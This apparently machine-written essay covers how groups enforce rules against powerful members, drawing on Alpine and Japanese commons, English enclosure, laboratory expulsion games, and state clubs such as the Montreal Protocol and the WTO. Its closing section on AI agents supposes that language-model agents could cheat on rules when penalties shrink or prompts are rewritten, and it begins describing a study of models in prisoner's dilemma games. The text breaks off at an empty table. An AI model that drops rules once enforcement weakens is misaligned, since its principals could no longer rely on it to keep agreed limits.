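A rule of 1517 forbids citizens to send more cows to the alp than they can feed over the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose research Ostrom used, found the villagers still enforcing it in the twentieth century. A local official fines anyone who sends too many cows and keeps half the money, which gives him a good reason to check for violations.

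The number of cows each family sends is easy to check. The village's herdsmen tend all the cows together over the summer and make cheese from the milk. Each family's share of the cheese depends on how many cows it sent, so somebody has to count them as soon as they arrive. A family that hid a cow from the count would lose its share of the cheese for that cow.

Under the rule, a farmer with twice as much hay may send twice as many cows, but he usually also owes twice as much work on the paths and cattle sheds. This probably makes the arrangement easier for larger farmers to accept. They cannot easily change it on their own, because all citizens vote on the village statutes.

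Törbel is weaker evidence about very powerful members. Families there divided their land equally among their children, which presumably kept any one family from holding far more land than the others for long.

### Small fines and staged ostracism

Ostrom was surprised that fines in these long-lived institutions were rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender could gain. In Spain, stealing water during a drought could save a farmer's entire crop. A fine of 2, imposed half the time, costs an offender 1 on average and could not deter anyone from cheating to gain 20, so something else must have kept most people honest.

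Ostrom argues in part that people are fallible and will often keep a rule as long as they trust others to keep it too. Monitoring gives them that assurance. A small fine reminds someone who has slipped to follow the rule, without driving him out of a group that still needs his work. If he keeps breaking it, the penalties can rise.

*Economics of Common Property Management Regimes* (Baland and Platteau, 2001) describes a fuller system of graduated sanctions, drawing on Margaret McKean's research on three Japanese villages between 1600 and 1867. Young men patrolled the commons on horseback every day, and in some villages every eligible man took a turn. Villagers first cut off social contact with a serious offender. If he showed no remorse, they stopped doing business with him, and finally they could banish him. They still helped him at funerals and fires while he was ostracized.

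The village might make the offender wear a bright red belt or unmatched socks to remind everyone whom to avoid. The clothing worked like one of Kandori's labels.

The villages also limited what a large household could take. When a product was scarce, the headman might open the reserve for two or three days and let each household send only one able-bodied adult, so a rich family with many workers could not use them all.

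A member that calculates carefully can exploit graduated sanctions. Suppose a network gives two warnings before permanent exclusion, and the member has an outside option of 4. It would cheat until it had used up both warnings, which would take four rounds on average, and then comply because the next offence could get it excluded. Warnings suit people who make mistakes or want to know whether anyone is watching. To deter a careful calculator, the early penalties need to outweigh what it gains from the offence.

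### Ostrom's principles in 77 cases

Ostrom proposed eight design principles that seemed to characterise successful commons institutions. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested them against 77 cases coded from 91 later studies. They split three of the principles into two parts each. A case fits a principle if the principle was present and the users managed the resource successfully, or if it was absent and they failed.

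| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| **1a. It is clear who may use the resource** | 53 | 10 |
| **1b. The resource itself has clear boundaries** | 29 | 13 |
| **2a. The rules suit local conditions** | 25 | 5 |
| **2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in** | 20 | 2 |
| **3. Most users can take part in changing the rules** | 36 | 13 |
| **4a. Somebody monitors the resource and its users** | 50 | 13 |
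| **4b. The monitors are users or answer to them** | 35 | 3 |
| **5. Penalties are graduated** | 25 | 11 |
| **6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply** | 32 | 10 |
| **7. The government lets users make their own rules** | 35 | 16 |
| **8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation** | 34 | 17 |

Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. Users succeeded in 27 of the 28 cases where the monitors were users or answered to them, but in only 2 of the 10 where the monitors were neither users nor accountable to them. Graduated sanctions had weaker support, as users succeeded in 13 of the 20 cases with them and 4 of the 16 without.

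These figures cannot show how much each principle helps. Researchers chose which villages to study, and many never mentioned some of the principles. The condition of a resource can also affect which principles people adopt. A study of 95 Indian forests found that trees were in worse condition where there were guards, probably because villagers hired guards after they saw the forest declining.

A written rule may also have no effect. In one comparison from Maharashtra, in western India, three communities all had graduated penalties for forest offences, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Some critics described a similar problem with principle 3, where villagers had a formal right to change the rules but powerful residents or officials made the decisions. A study that recorded only the formal right would miss this. None of the eight principles mentions inequality among users.

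### When a large user pays for everyone

Inequality can help a group to look after its resource. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a member with a large enough stake in a shared benefit may pay for all of it, because its own share is worth more than the whole cost. Baland and Platteau give a model in which users share a benefit, such as the water from a well-kept canal, in fixed proportions. If the group spends g on maintenance, the canal yields G(g), and a user with share s gets s · G(g) less whatever it spent. That user keeps spending until

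s · G′(g) = 1

where G′(g) is the extra yield from one more unit of maintenance. Only the user with the largest share pays anything, since everyone else is content to stop sooner.

Suppose spending a total of g on a canal yields water worth G(g) = 20√g. If ten farmers have equal shares of the land, they spend a total of 1, the canal yields 20, and each gets water worth 2. If one farmer has half the land and five others have a tenth each, the large farmer spends 25 and the canal yields 100. Each small farmer then gets water worth 10, five times as much as under equal shares, without spending anything.

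The other farmers also have little reason to punish the large farmer. If they expelled him and divided his water among themselves, each would have a fifth of the canal, but together they would spend only 4 on it. The yield would fall to 40, leaving each with about 7 instead of 10. The large farmer would therefore be exempt from other rules in practice, because he could break them and stay.

The large user is safe from expulsion only because the others maintain the canal so badly without him. If the five small users could agree to share the work and enforce that agreement, they would do best to spend 100, and each would have 20 left after costs. A commons institution that can enforce maintenance among small users therefore makes the threat to expel a large one much more believable.

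A moderate degree of inequality may be the worst for conservation. Baland and Platteau illustrate this with a model by Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan in which two fishers decide whether to let a stock grow. Suppose there are 100 fish now, any left in the water will triple by next season, and the two fishers can together catch at most 300 per season.

- **Equal fleets.** If both wait, each catches 150 next season. Neither gains by fishing early, since it would get only 100.
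- **A 70/30 split.** The smaller fisher would get 90 by waiting but 99 by fishing in both seasons. It catches 90 fish now, so few remain that the larger one fishes too, and the stock disappears.
- **A 90/10 split.** The smaller fisher still fishes early, but it can take only 30. The larger one waits, and catches 189 next season.

Even the equal fishers can end in ruin, because each will fish immediately if they expect the other to. But the middle case is the only one where ruin is the sole equilibrium.

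### When a large user leaves or blocks the rules

These models have no rules that limit use. Baland and Platteau argue in *The Ambiguous Impact of Inequality on Local Resource Management* that inequality is more clearly harmful when users try to agree on such rules. Practical rules are often crude and affect large and small users very differently. A quota of 20 tonnes each does not affect a fisher who normally catches 15, but takes away most of the income of one who catches 100. *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II* (1998), also by Baland and Platteau, proves more generally that the more unequal the users are, the less a crude rule can improve the outcome while still benefiting everyone.

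*Unequal Irrigators*, by Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson, gives the example of the shrimp fishery in southern Texas, where setting a different quota for each fisher would have been too hard to administer. The only practical option was the same quota for everyone. The most productive fishers stood to lose from a uniform quota, so they had reason to oppose it.

A large user can also exploit the resource and then leave. In Senegal, the Mouride, a nationwide organisation, cleared a forest to grow groundnuts. The crop soon exhausted the soil, but the Mouride could open up new land elsewhere. Local farmers and herders, who had used the forest more lightly, were left with the depleted land. In Mali and Mauritania, the owners of large herds, who often lived elsewhere, were much less interested in preventing overgrazing than small herders were.

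This exit was worse than Bremen's, which did the other towns little harm. The Mouride left the other users with a damaged forest, and threatening to exclude the Mouride from it would have had little effect once the soil was worn out.

Poor users sometimes do this too. In another part of Senegal, refugees from Guinea, often landless, cut down trees to make charcoal for the cities. They too had less reason to care about the forest's future than people who expected to stay.

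Before the modern state of Rajasthan, in India, was formed, the strongest users of village pastures in its western part also controlled access to them. These were big landlords called *jagirdars*. According to Baland and Platteau, they charged grazing taxes, closed parts of the pasture in turn, employed watchmen, fined offenders and made poorer users do the maintenance. The grass and trees survived, but nobody could fine a jagirdar. After some of the pastures passed into private hands, large landowners could grow or buy their own fodder, and they lost interest in looking after what was still shared.

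Irrigation provides the best statistical evidence. Tang compared 27 systems from published case studies. Where family incomes were fairly equal, 89% of systems were well maintained and had farmers who mostly followed the rules, compared with 75% where inequality was moderate and 17% where it was high. Bardhan studied 48 systems in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and found worse maintenance where landholdings were more unequal. Farmers also broke the rules more often where they had good transport links to a town, as one would expect if outside jobs made them less dependent on the canal.

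A few results support Olson. Khwaja studied 123 roads, canals and other projects in northern Pakistan and found that maintenance worsened as landholding became more unequal, then improved at high levels of inequality, much as in the fishing example. But most of the field studies that Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson reviewed found that inequality was harmful, and they may understate the harm because community systems that have collapsed can't be studied.

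Better technology sometimes made cooperation harder. In Nepal, Lam found that irrigation systems with modern headworks, the structures that divert water from a river, performed worse than those without them. He thinks the headworks strengthened the bargaining position of farmers near the source. These farmers get the water first, and with a permanent structure they presumably depend less on their downstream neighbours for repairs.

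### How large landowners enclosed the English commons

Until the eighteenth century, many English villages farmed in *open fields*. Each farmer owned strips of land scattered across two or three huge fields, and after the harvest the villagers could graze their animals there. They also had rights on the *commons*, such as pasturing a cow, cutting turf for fuel or digging clay. *Enclosure* replaced the strips and commons with compact private farms and abolished the shared rights.

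Landowners could enclose a whole parish privately only if all of them agreed, so one smallholder could block the change. From about 1750 they increasingly asked Parliament for an act to override objectors. According to *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024), the petitioners listed every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether its owner was for, against or indifferent. Parliament had no official threshold at first, but it usually wanted support from the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land by value.

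In a parish where three families owned land worth £7,500 and 50 smallholders owned £50 each, the three families could override the smallholders. People who grazed a cow on the common but owned no land were not on the list.

If the act passed, commissioners heard everyone's claims and divided up the land. Some rights were much easier to prove than others, and not all earned compensation. Owners also had to pay for lawyers, surveyors, fences and roads, which cost an average of at least £12 an acre. For a farmer with 20 acres this came to £240, nearly five times what such a farm earned in a year. Anyone who could not borrow the money might have to sell. After the enclosure of Barton-upon-Humber, the three families who had pushed for it owned 63% of the parish. A Cato Institute brief by Heldring and colleagues cites earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell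 by 21% in enclosed parishes and did not change in the others.

Enclosure's effect on farm productivity is harder to establish, because parishes chose whether to apply for an act. Those that had already enclosed much of their land by private agreement had less to gain, and may already have been more productive. Heldring and colleagues therefore used differences in how easily bills got through Parliament, where a committee, mostly of local MPs, checked each bill against a long list of formal requirements. They estimated how easily a parish could have obtained an act, whether or not it applied, from the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes with similar MPs.

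By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% in the parishes for which easier approval made the difference. The estimated effect for the average parish was 75 to 78% smaller, or about 10 to 11%. Robert Allen had earlier compared 231 farms from the 1760s and found slightly lower yields on enclosed land, and he later estimated the gain from enclosure at 1.9%. Heldring and colleagues think such comparisons understate the effect because many "open" parishes were already partly enclosed. Still, their estimate for the average parish is much closer to Allen's figures than their 45% estimate is.

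Enclosure greatly increased inequality. It raised the Gini coefficient of land values by 0.22, compared with a sample average of 0.74. The coefficient runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one owner has everything).

Most historians now think that the commissioners who carried out enclosure were honest and followed the law carefully, so the large owners' advantage came from the voting rule. Parliament formally consulted the villagers through notices on the church door, public meetings and a right of appeal, but it counted votes by land instead of by person. The strongest users achieved capture by using the law to exclude the others, without breaking any rule of the commons.

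The old system had drawbacks too. Enclosed parishes grew more turnips, adopted better crop rotations and had fewer bad roads. These improvements had been hard to arrange when every change needed the neighbours' consent. Heldring and colleagues argue that reform had stalled because people expected to lose from it. Giving every owner a veto protected smallholders but also blocked improvements that might have paid for their compensation. In the English villages, outside authority helped the strongest members overrule the rest, whereas it had helped the Hanseatic League discipline Cologne.

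### Voting people out in the laboratory

Villages differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of exclusion. *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) isolated it with 128 students at Brown University, who played 15 rounds of a game in groups of 16. In each round, every player received 10 experimental dollars and decided how much to put into a common fund. Every dollar in the fund paid 20 cents to each of the 16 members. If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 dollars instead of 10. But a contributor got back only 20 cents of each dollar, so anyone who cared only about money would keep it all.

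Half the groups first played without any way to expel members. Their contributions started at 67% of what the players had, fell to 31% by the third round and ended at 8%.

The same groups then played again with a vote after every round except the last. Each player could see what the others had contributed. If at least half of the group voted against someone, that person moved permanently to a second group, where members received only 5 dollars per round and had no vote. Each player who voted for a successful expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, worth about one real cent.

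Contributions now began at 83% and reached 98% by the twelfth round. The groups expelled 4.5 members on average. Groups that had the vote from the start expelled only 2.25 on average in their first game and 1.25 in their second. In that second game, every remaining member contributed the maximum from round 10 to round 13. Average earnings were higher with the vote than without it, even counting the expelled players.

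The votes worked partly as warnings. Players who received a few votes, but not enough to be expelled, usually contributed more in the next round. The groups expelled only the lowest or second-lowest contributors.

Contributions fell sharply in the last round, when nobody could be expelled. Cinyabuguma and colleagues think the players relied so heavily on the threat that they never learned to trust one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* describes a variation in which players could vote to expel others only once, after round 5. Some groups could also vote after round 10 to punish those who remained, and this second threat raised contributions in the rounds before that vote.

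In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe, voters lost nothing by expelling a shirker. In this experiment they lost money, both through the fee and because the expelled players had been contributing about 6 dollars on average, which was worth 1.20 dollars per round to every other member. If all the players had cared only about money, and had known this about one another, none of them would have voted to expel anybody. Expulsions happened because enough players were willing to lose a little money to punish someone who contributed less than they did.

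But no player in this experiment was powerful. They all started with the same money and faced the same poor alternative if expelled. Suppose one player had received 100 dollars per round and contributed half. Expelling that player would have cost each of the others 10 dollars per round, as much as their entire allowance, so they would have been much less likely to vote for it. The players also had equal votes. If votes had been proportional to wealth, as they were in enclosure, a player with more than half the money could have expelled anyone else and blocked its own expulsion.

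### Cooperation between unequal players

In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) studied groups whose members differed in how much money they had and how productive their contributions were. Players could not expel one another. They could only sanction others by ceasing to cooperate, which works best when everyone has a similar amount to lose. Groups did best overall when the more productive members also had more money. Cooperation soon broke down when the less productive members had more.

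The reason is easiest to see with two players, one with 25 and the other with 75. The game multiplies the poorer player's contribution by 1.9 and the richer player's by 1.3, then divides the total equally. If both contribute everything, each gets 72.5. The richer player would have 75 if it kept its money, so it loses nothing if the other stops cooperating. If the multipliers are swapped, full cooperation gives each player 87.5, and both would be worse off if it ended.

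Asking the richer player to contribute less would also help. In the first version, if the poorer player contributes everything, the richer one gains from cooperating as long as it can keep a little over 7 of its 75. The poorer player would still end up with about 68, far more than the 25 it would have alone. Letting the richer player keep a tenth of its money could therefore persuade it to cooperate, even though it would leave if both had to sacrifice equally.

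## Have clubs of states restrained great powers?

The richer player in that game cooperates only if the terms suit it, because nobody can order it to contribute. Great powers are in much the same position. Nordhaus (2015) points out in *Climate Clubs* that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so international agreements are essentially voluntary.

States have still formed many *clubs*, which Nordhaus defines as voluntary groups whose members share the cost of something that benefits them all. He thinks a club can last only if each member gains even after paying its dues, nobody wants to leave, and members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. Each of the five clubs below had to deal with at least one very strong state.

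| Club | What membership offered | Outside option | Who could exclude | What the strong state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | Trade in certain chemicals | Got worse as others joined | Every member, by refusing to trade | The United States promoted the rules |
| **European deficit rules** | A shared currency | Poor | Nobody, though ministers could impose fines | France and Germany broke the limit unpunished |
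| **World Trade Organization (WTO)** | Low tariffs | Good for a country with a huge market | Nobody, though a wronged member could raise tariffs | The United States often complied, then disabled the appeals court |
| **International Whaling Commission** | A vote, and legal cover for research hunts | Whales in its own waters | Nobody tried | Japan left |
| **Western payment and trade networks** | Banking, technology and customers | Trade with China, India and others | The United States, the EU and their allies | Russia kept fighting |

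### A tariff on outsiders

Climate change shows why voluntary agreements tend to be weak. Suppose each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide. Nordhaus estimates that $21 of this falls outside the United States, so an American government that cared only about its own country would charge polluters about $4. A treaty can set a higher charge, but each member does better by leaving the emissions cuts to others. In a simple model with identical countries, he finds that only groups of two or three are stable, however many countries there are.

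His remedy is a club whose members all charge an agreed carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is an *external penalty*, a penalty that takes away something unrelated to the original dispute. The figures below are his estimates of what the United States would gain or lose each year, in billions of dollars, if all other rich countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25.

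| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| **4% tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if there is one. Most of the change comes from a reward for joining, the $36.7 billion the United States would gain as a member by charging the tariff on countries still outside. That reward disappears once every country has joined, but the penalty for leaving is then at its largest. Nordhaus estimates that even with a 2% tariff, leaving would lose the United States $10 billion a year, slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

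Nordhaus simulated 44 versions of the club, dividing the world into 15 countries and regions. None joined without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains. At $50, it took about 5%, and at $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower under the $100 club than under the $50 one, because most countries stayed out of the $100 club and paid the tariff, which cost them little when so few members were charging it.

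The United States joined in 70% of the versions with a tariff, China and Russia in 63%, and India in 53%. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes a club with weaker requirements for most countries. The United States and the EU would form an inner tier, and other countries would only have to charge a fixed fraction of that tier's average carbon price to avoid tariffs. In this model, the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination.

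Nordhaus assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. The recent history of the WTO suggests that this rule would be hard to enforce against a great power.

### When states will carry out a threat

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, is more doubtful about trade threats. A threat has to be severe to work, but more severe threats are usually less believable. A country that considers the demand unfair may also start a trade war.

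The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, shows how excluding one member can hurt others. Its members could stop a country that broke its emissions limit from trading emissions permits. Suspending a country that sold a lot of permits would raise the price and hurt buyers, while suspending one that bought a lot would lower the price and hurt sellers. Either way, some law-abiding members would have a reason to object. Suspending a small trader would hardly affect the price, so the threat is most believable against countries that trade few permits.

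Eichner and Pethig (2015) similarly find that, in their numerical model of a climate agreement, a trade embargo on free riders can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. Under some conditions an embargo would hold a global agreement together, but the members would not be willing to impose it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Barrett's main example of a believable threat is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, it also barred developing countries in the treaty from exporting the chemicals to non-members.

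A later version, also published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, makes an exception for a non-member that supplies its data and is found by the members to be in full compliance. Access to trade therefore depends on what a country does, even if it never joins.

Members had a selfish reason to enforce the ban, because it prevented what economists call *leakage*. If they had cut their own production but kept importing, factories elsewhere would have taken over the business, and the members would have paid for cuts that did little for the ozone layer. According to Barrett, they never had to carry out the threat.

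The ban also became more powerful as the club grew. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a model of Barrett's in which members and non-members don't trade with each other. Suppose there are 100 equal countries, cutting out the chemicals costs each country 20 after counting its own benefit, and each lost trading partner costs it 1. If 30 others have joined, joining costs a country 20 plus 69 lost partners, or 89, while staying out costs 30. If 60 others have joined, joining costs 59 and staying out costs 60, so the country joins, and so does every country after it.

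Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find more generally, in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, that linking trade to a shared benefit produces, at best, a coordination game like Salib and Goldstein's assurance game. Someone has to recruit the first 60 countries, and one very large economy can take the place of many small ones.

The United States played that part, but not because it feared losing trade. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) explains that the country had already restricted these chemicals at home and that its companies expected stricter laws. DuPont, the major CFC manufacturer, and an American industry association called for international rules so that foreign competitors would face the same costs. Such rules would also bring foreign customers to companies developing substitutes. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*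 adds that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs, and that some influential states would have gained even by acting alone. The United States would therefore probably have made large cuts without a threat of exclusion.

The threat may have mattered more to countries that imported their CFCs. But from 1990 the rich members also offered to pay developing countries' costs, and they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The treaty had 170 members by September 1999 and, according to the WTO, reached universal ratification in 2009. The ban and the payments affected many of the same countries at the same time, so we can't tell from these totals how much each increased membership. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries ratified the treaty's later amendments faster when they had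 liberalised trade. This is consistent with Barrett's account, although governments that favour open trade may simply be more willing to sign treaties.

The members also made it harder for large users to block tighter rules. At first, speeding up the timetable required the votes of two thirds of the members, together accounting for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. The London amendments of 1990 replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developed and developing countries, so a large consumer could lose the vote and still have to comply.

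### France, Germany and the European deficit rules

The countries that adopted the euro worried that heavy borrowing by one government would harm the others. They agreed to keep budget deficits below 3% of annual output, and in 1997 they added a timetable of penalties, largely at Germany's insistence. A persistent offender would have to pay an interest-free deposit of up to 0.5% of its output, which would become a fine if it did not correct the problem within two years. Because a member owed the deposit only after breaking the rules, the other members had to agree to collect it.

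Portugal was the first country to face the procedure, after its deficit exceeded the limit in 2001. It cut spending and raised taxes. France and Germany then broke the limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving both countries to the last stage before penalties. The finance ministers rejected the recommendation, put the procedure on hold and accepted promises of future cuts. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain opposed the deal.

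The voting rules made this outcome likely. A country could not vote on its own case, but France and Germany could vote on each other's. Larger countries had more votes, and the euro countries other than the accused held 60 in total. The Commission needed 40, so 21 were enough to block it. France and Germany could each supply 10 for the other, and Italy, which had budget problems of its own, had another 10.

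The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court ruled that the ministers could reject a recommendation, but could not replace the official procedure with their own. The ruling did not lead to a fine. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules, giving countries more time and accepting more excuses.

This is an almost pure case of exemption. Leaving the euro would have been extremely costly for France and Germany, so their outside options were poor. But the treaties provided no way to expel them, and the other governments were reluctant to fine their largest customers during a slump, especially when they might face fines themselves later. Both countries brought their deficits below 3% by 2006, but economic growth helped and no penalty was imminent, so the threat of one explains little of the reduction.

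Smaller countries later received similar leniency. In 2016 the governments set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero.

### The United States and the trade court

If WTO judges find a violation and the offender does not correct it, the country that brought the case may raise its own tariffs in return. The other members do not join in, so this is not community enforcement. The harm to the offender depends on the size of the complainant's market.

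After the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, a WTO panel and then the appeals judges ruled against it. The EU, which has a very large market, prepared tariffs on politically sensitive products such as Florida citrus fruit, to start in December 2003, less than a year before a US presidential election. Barrett reports that President George W. Bush removed the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's deadline. But by then the United States had protected its steelmakers for well over a year without retaliation. Barrett thinks this delay is probably why breaking the rules was attractive.

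The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda had much less leverage. It won a case against the United States about cross-border gambling and claimed more than $3.4 billion in lost trade, but arbitrators valued the loss at $21 million a year. By early 2012 the United States had done nothing to comply.

That dispute is one of 37 American defeats that Brewster and Chilton studied in *Supplying Compliance* (2014). By early 2012 the United States had complied in 24 of them but not fully in the other 13. Compliance took nearly three years on average from the first request for talks. The amount the United States exported to the complaining country, a rough measure of how much retaliation could hurt, made no clear difference. The best predictor of non-compliance was needing Congress to change a law, which raised the chance by 42 to 63 percentage points.

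The sample is small, and a general fear of retaliation could have improved compliance in every case without showing up in the comparison. But the results suggest that American politics mattered more than the strength of the particular country threatening to retaliate.

The United States had pushed for this court in the 1990s because defendants could block rulings under the previous system. It then became a frequent defendant. *U.S. "Wins" and "Losses" in WTO Disputes* (2020) counts 84 cases against it that led to an adopted ruling, and 72 of those rulings found at least one violation. Kucik's *The Crisis in Geneva* puts its overall loss rate as a defendant at 89%, slightly below the 92% average for all members, so the judges do not seem to have treated it more harshly than other members.

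Successive American governments nevertheless complained that the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, was inventing obligations that members had never accepted. The WTO appoints appeals judges by consensus, so a single member can stop an appointment. The United States blocked new judges as the old ones' terms ended. Guaranteed, binding two-stage dispute settlement ended on 11 December 2019, according to EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy it inherited from Trump.

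A country that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The appeal keeps the ruling from becoming final and delays any authorised retaliation. The United States did this itself in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

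On 24 November 2026, 132 members asked to start filling the vacancies on the WTO's appeals court, and the request failed for the 102nd time. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States cited 56 examples of the court exceeding its powers. At the same meeting, the United States opposed Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs of 25% and 12.5%. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals in disputes among themselves. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports little sign of a wider settlement.

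The United States has still not fully complied with some old WTO rulings. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative promised to keep consulting Congress about two cases that other members brought in 1999, one on Japanese steel and one on copyright.

This outcome is closest to capture. The United States cannot write the judges' decisions, but its veto determines whether an appeal can ever end. It remains a member but has removed much of the threat that came with membership. Any other member that loses before a panel can also escape the ruling by filing an appeal that cannot end, so the strongest member has weakened the rules for everybody.

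### Japan and the whaling commission

Japan could not block the whaling commission's decisions in this way, and it eventually left. States set up the commission in 1946 to support "the orderly development of the whaling industry", but most members later turned against whaling, and a ban on commercial hunting took effect in the 1980s. Japan regarded the ban as temporary. The Conversation's *Japan resumes commercial whaling* reports that members voted down a proposal to resume hunting and supported making the ban permanent. Japan then withdrew, and its withdrawal took effect in mid-2019.

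In the 1980s the United States persuaded Japan to accept the ban on commercial whaling by threatening to cut Japan's fishing rights in American waters. By the end of the decade, American fishing companies had taken over those grounds anyway, so the United States could no longer make that threat.

Before Japan left the International Whaling Commission, it hunted whales under an exception for scientific research. Proto Thema's *Japanese whalers bring home 1st commercial catch in 31 years* (2019) reports that Japan caught 637 whales in the Antarctic and the north-west Pacific under its research programme. After leaving, it hunted only in its own waters and set a limit of 227 whales for the rest of 2019.

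The hunt has since grown somewhat. Japan added fin whales in 2024, according to Reuters' *Japan to start hunting fin whales after five years of commercial whaling* (2024), and its main whaling company launched a new factory ship that year. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's figures for 2025 include 143 Bryde's whales, 60 fin whales and 35 sei whales. The total quota for 2026 is 412 whales, according to World Animal News' *Japan’s 2026 Whaling Season Underway As 412 Whales Face Slaughter*.

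Japan still follows some of the commission's practices. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Japan attends the commission's meetings as an observer, and lists catch limits below 1% of the estimated population for each species. The Fisheries Agency's *Whaling Affairs* describes limits calculated in line with the commission's method.

By leaving, Japan lost the treaty exception that had given its Antarctic hunts legal cover, but it might have cut those hunts back anyway. The Canary reports that the research programme lost 1.6 billion yen in its last year, and that Japanese people each ate only 30 to 40 grams of whale meat a year. The other members never excluded Japan, and they had little to withhold from a country that could hunt in its own waters. Japan could do without the club, as Bremen could when it ignored the Hanseatic embargo of Norway, though in Japan's case this was partly because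 demand for whale meat had fallen.

### Russia after 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments warned that an invasion would bring severe economic penalties. The threat did not deter Russia, and the governments then carried out much of it. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging network for international payments, and restricted sales of advanced technology to Russia.

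The sanctioning states did not exclude Russia completely, because Europe still needed its gas. At first they left Gazprombank, which handled many of the gas payments, connected to SWIFT. Nordhaus gave nearly the same example in 2015, warning that European sanctions on Russian energy companies would probably raise prices for Europeans too. The tariffs he proposed on outsiders are meant to benefit the countries that impose them, whereas an energy boycott hurts both sides.

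China and India did not join the ban. Trade between China and Russia rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024. Russia supplied about 2% of India's imported oil before the invasion and over a third within two years. Russian companies also paid intermediaries in other countries to obtain restricted goods. These channels were often slower and more expensive than the ones they replaced, but they made Russia's outside option much better than it would have been under a worldwide ban.

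The economic cost of sanctions to Russia is hard to measure. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected Russian output to fall by 8.5% that year, but it fell by less than 2% and then grew strongly in 2023 and 2024. Much of that growth came from military production, which raises measured output without making people better off. In December 2023 the US Treasury estimated that Russia's economy was more than 5% smaller than forecasters had expected before the invasion. That figure also includes the effects of the war itself, such as the loss of workers who joined the army or left the country.

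Russia's central bank had raised its interest rate to 21% by the end of 2024, as military spending and a shortage of workers drove up prices. Sanctions probably made the war more expensive and some weapons harder to build. But the government valued its war aims more than what it lost, and was still fighting in 2026.

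## Do today's AI agents respond to sanctions and exclusion?

Russia judged its war aims worth the sanctions, but an AI agent may not weigh a penalty at all. One agent may keep a rule because it fears exclusion, and another because its prompt (the written instructions it works from) includes that rule. They behave the same way as long as the penalty and the prompt don't change. Only the first should start to cheat if the penalty shrinks, but if somebody rewrites the prompt, the second may cheat however heavy the penalty is.

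### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two cheats get 1 each, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, and together the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

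The models first played each game once, with nothing to discourage cheating. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. Under *repetition*, the same players kept meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under *reputation*, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had recently behaved. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

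Under *mediation*, a player could let a mediator move for it, following a rule that everyone knew. A good rule is to cooperate if all the players delegate, and otherwise to cheat on behalf of those who did. Under *contracts*, players agreed on payments that depended on their moves. If a player who cheats in the prisoner's dilemma has to pay its partner 2, cheating a cooperator brings 1, while cooperating with it brings 2, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the partner does. The players proposed the mediators and contracts and voted to choose one.

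In the scores below, 0 is what players earn if everyone cheats and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
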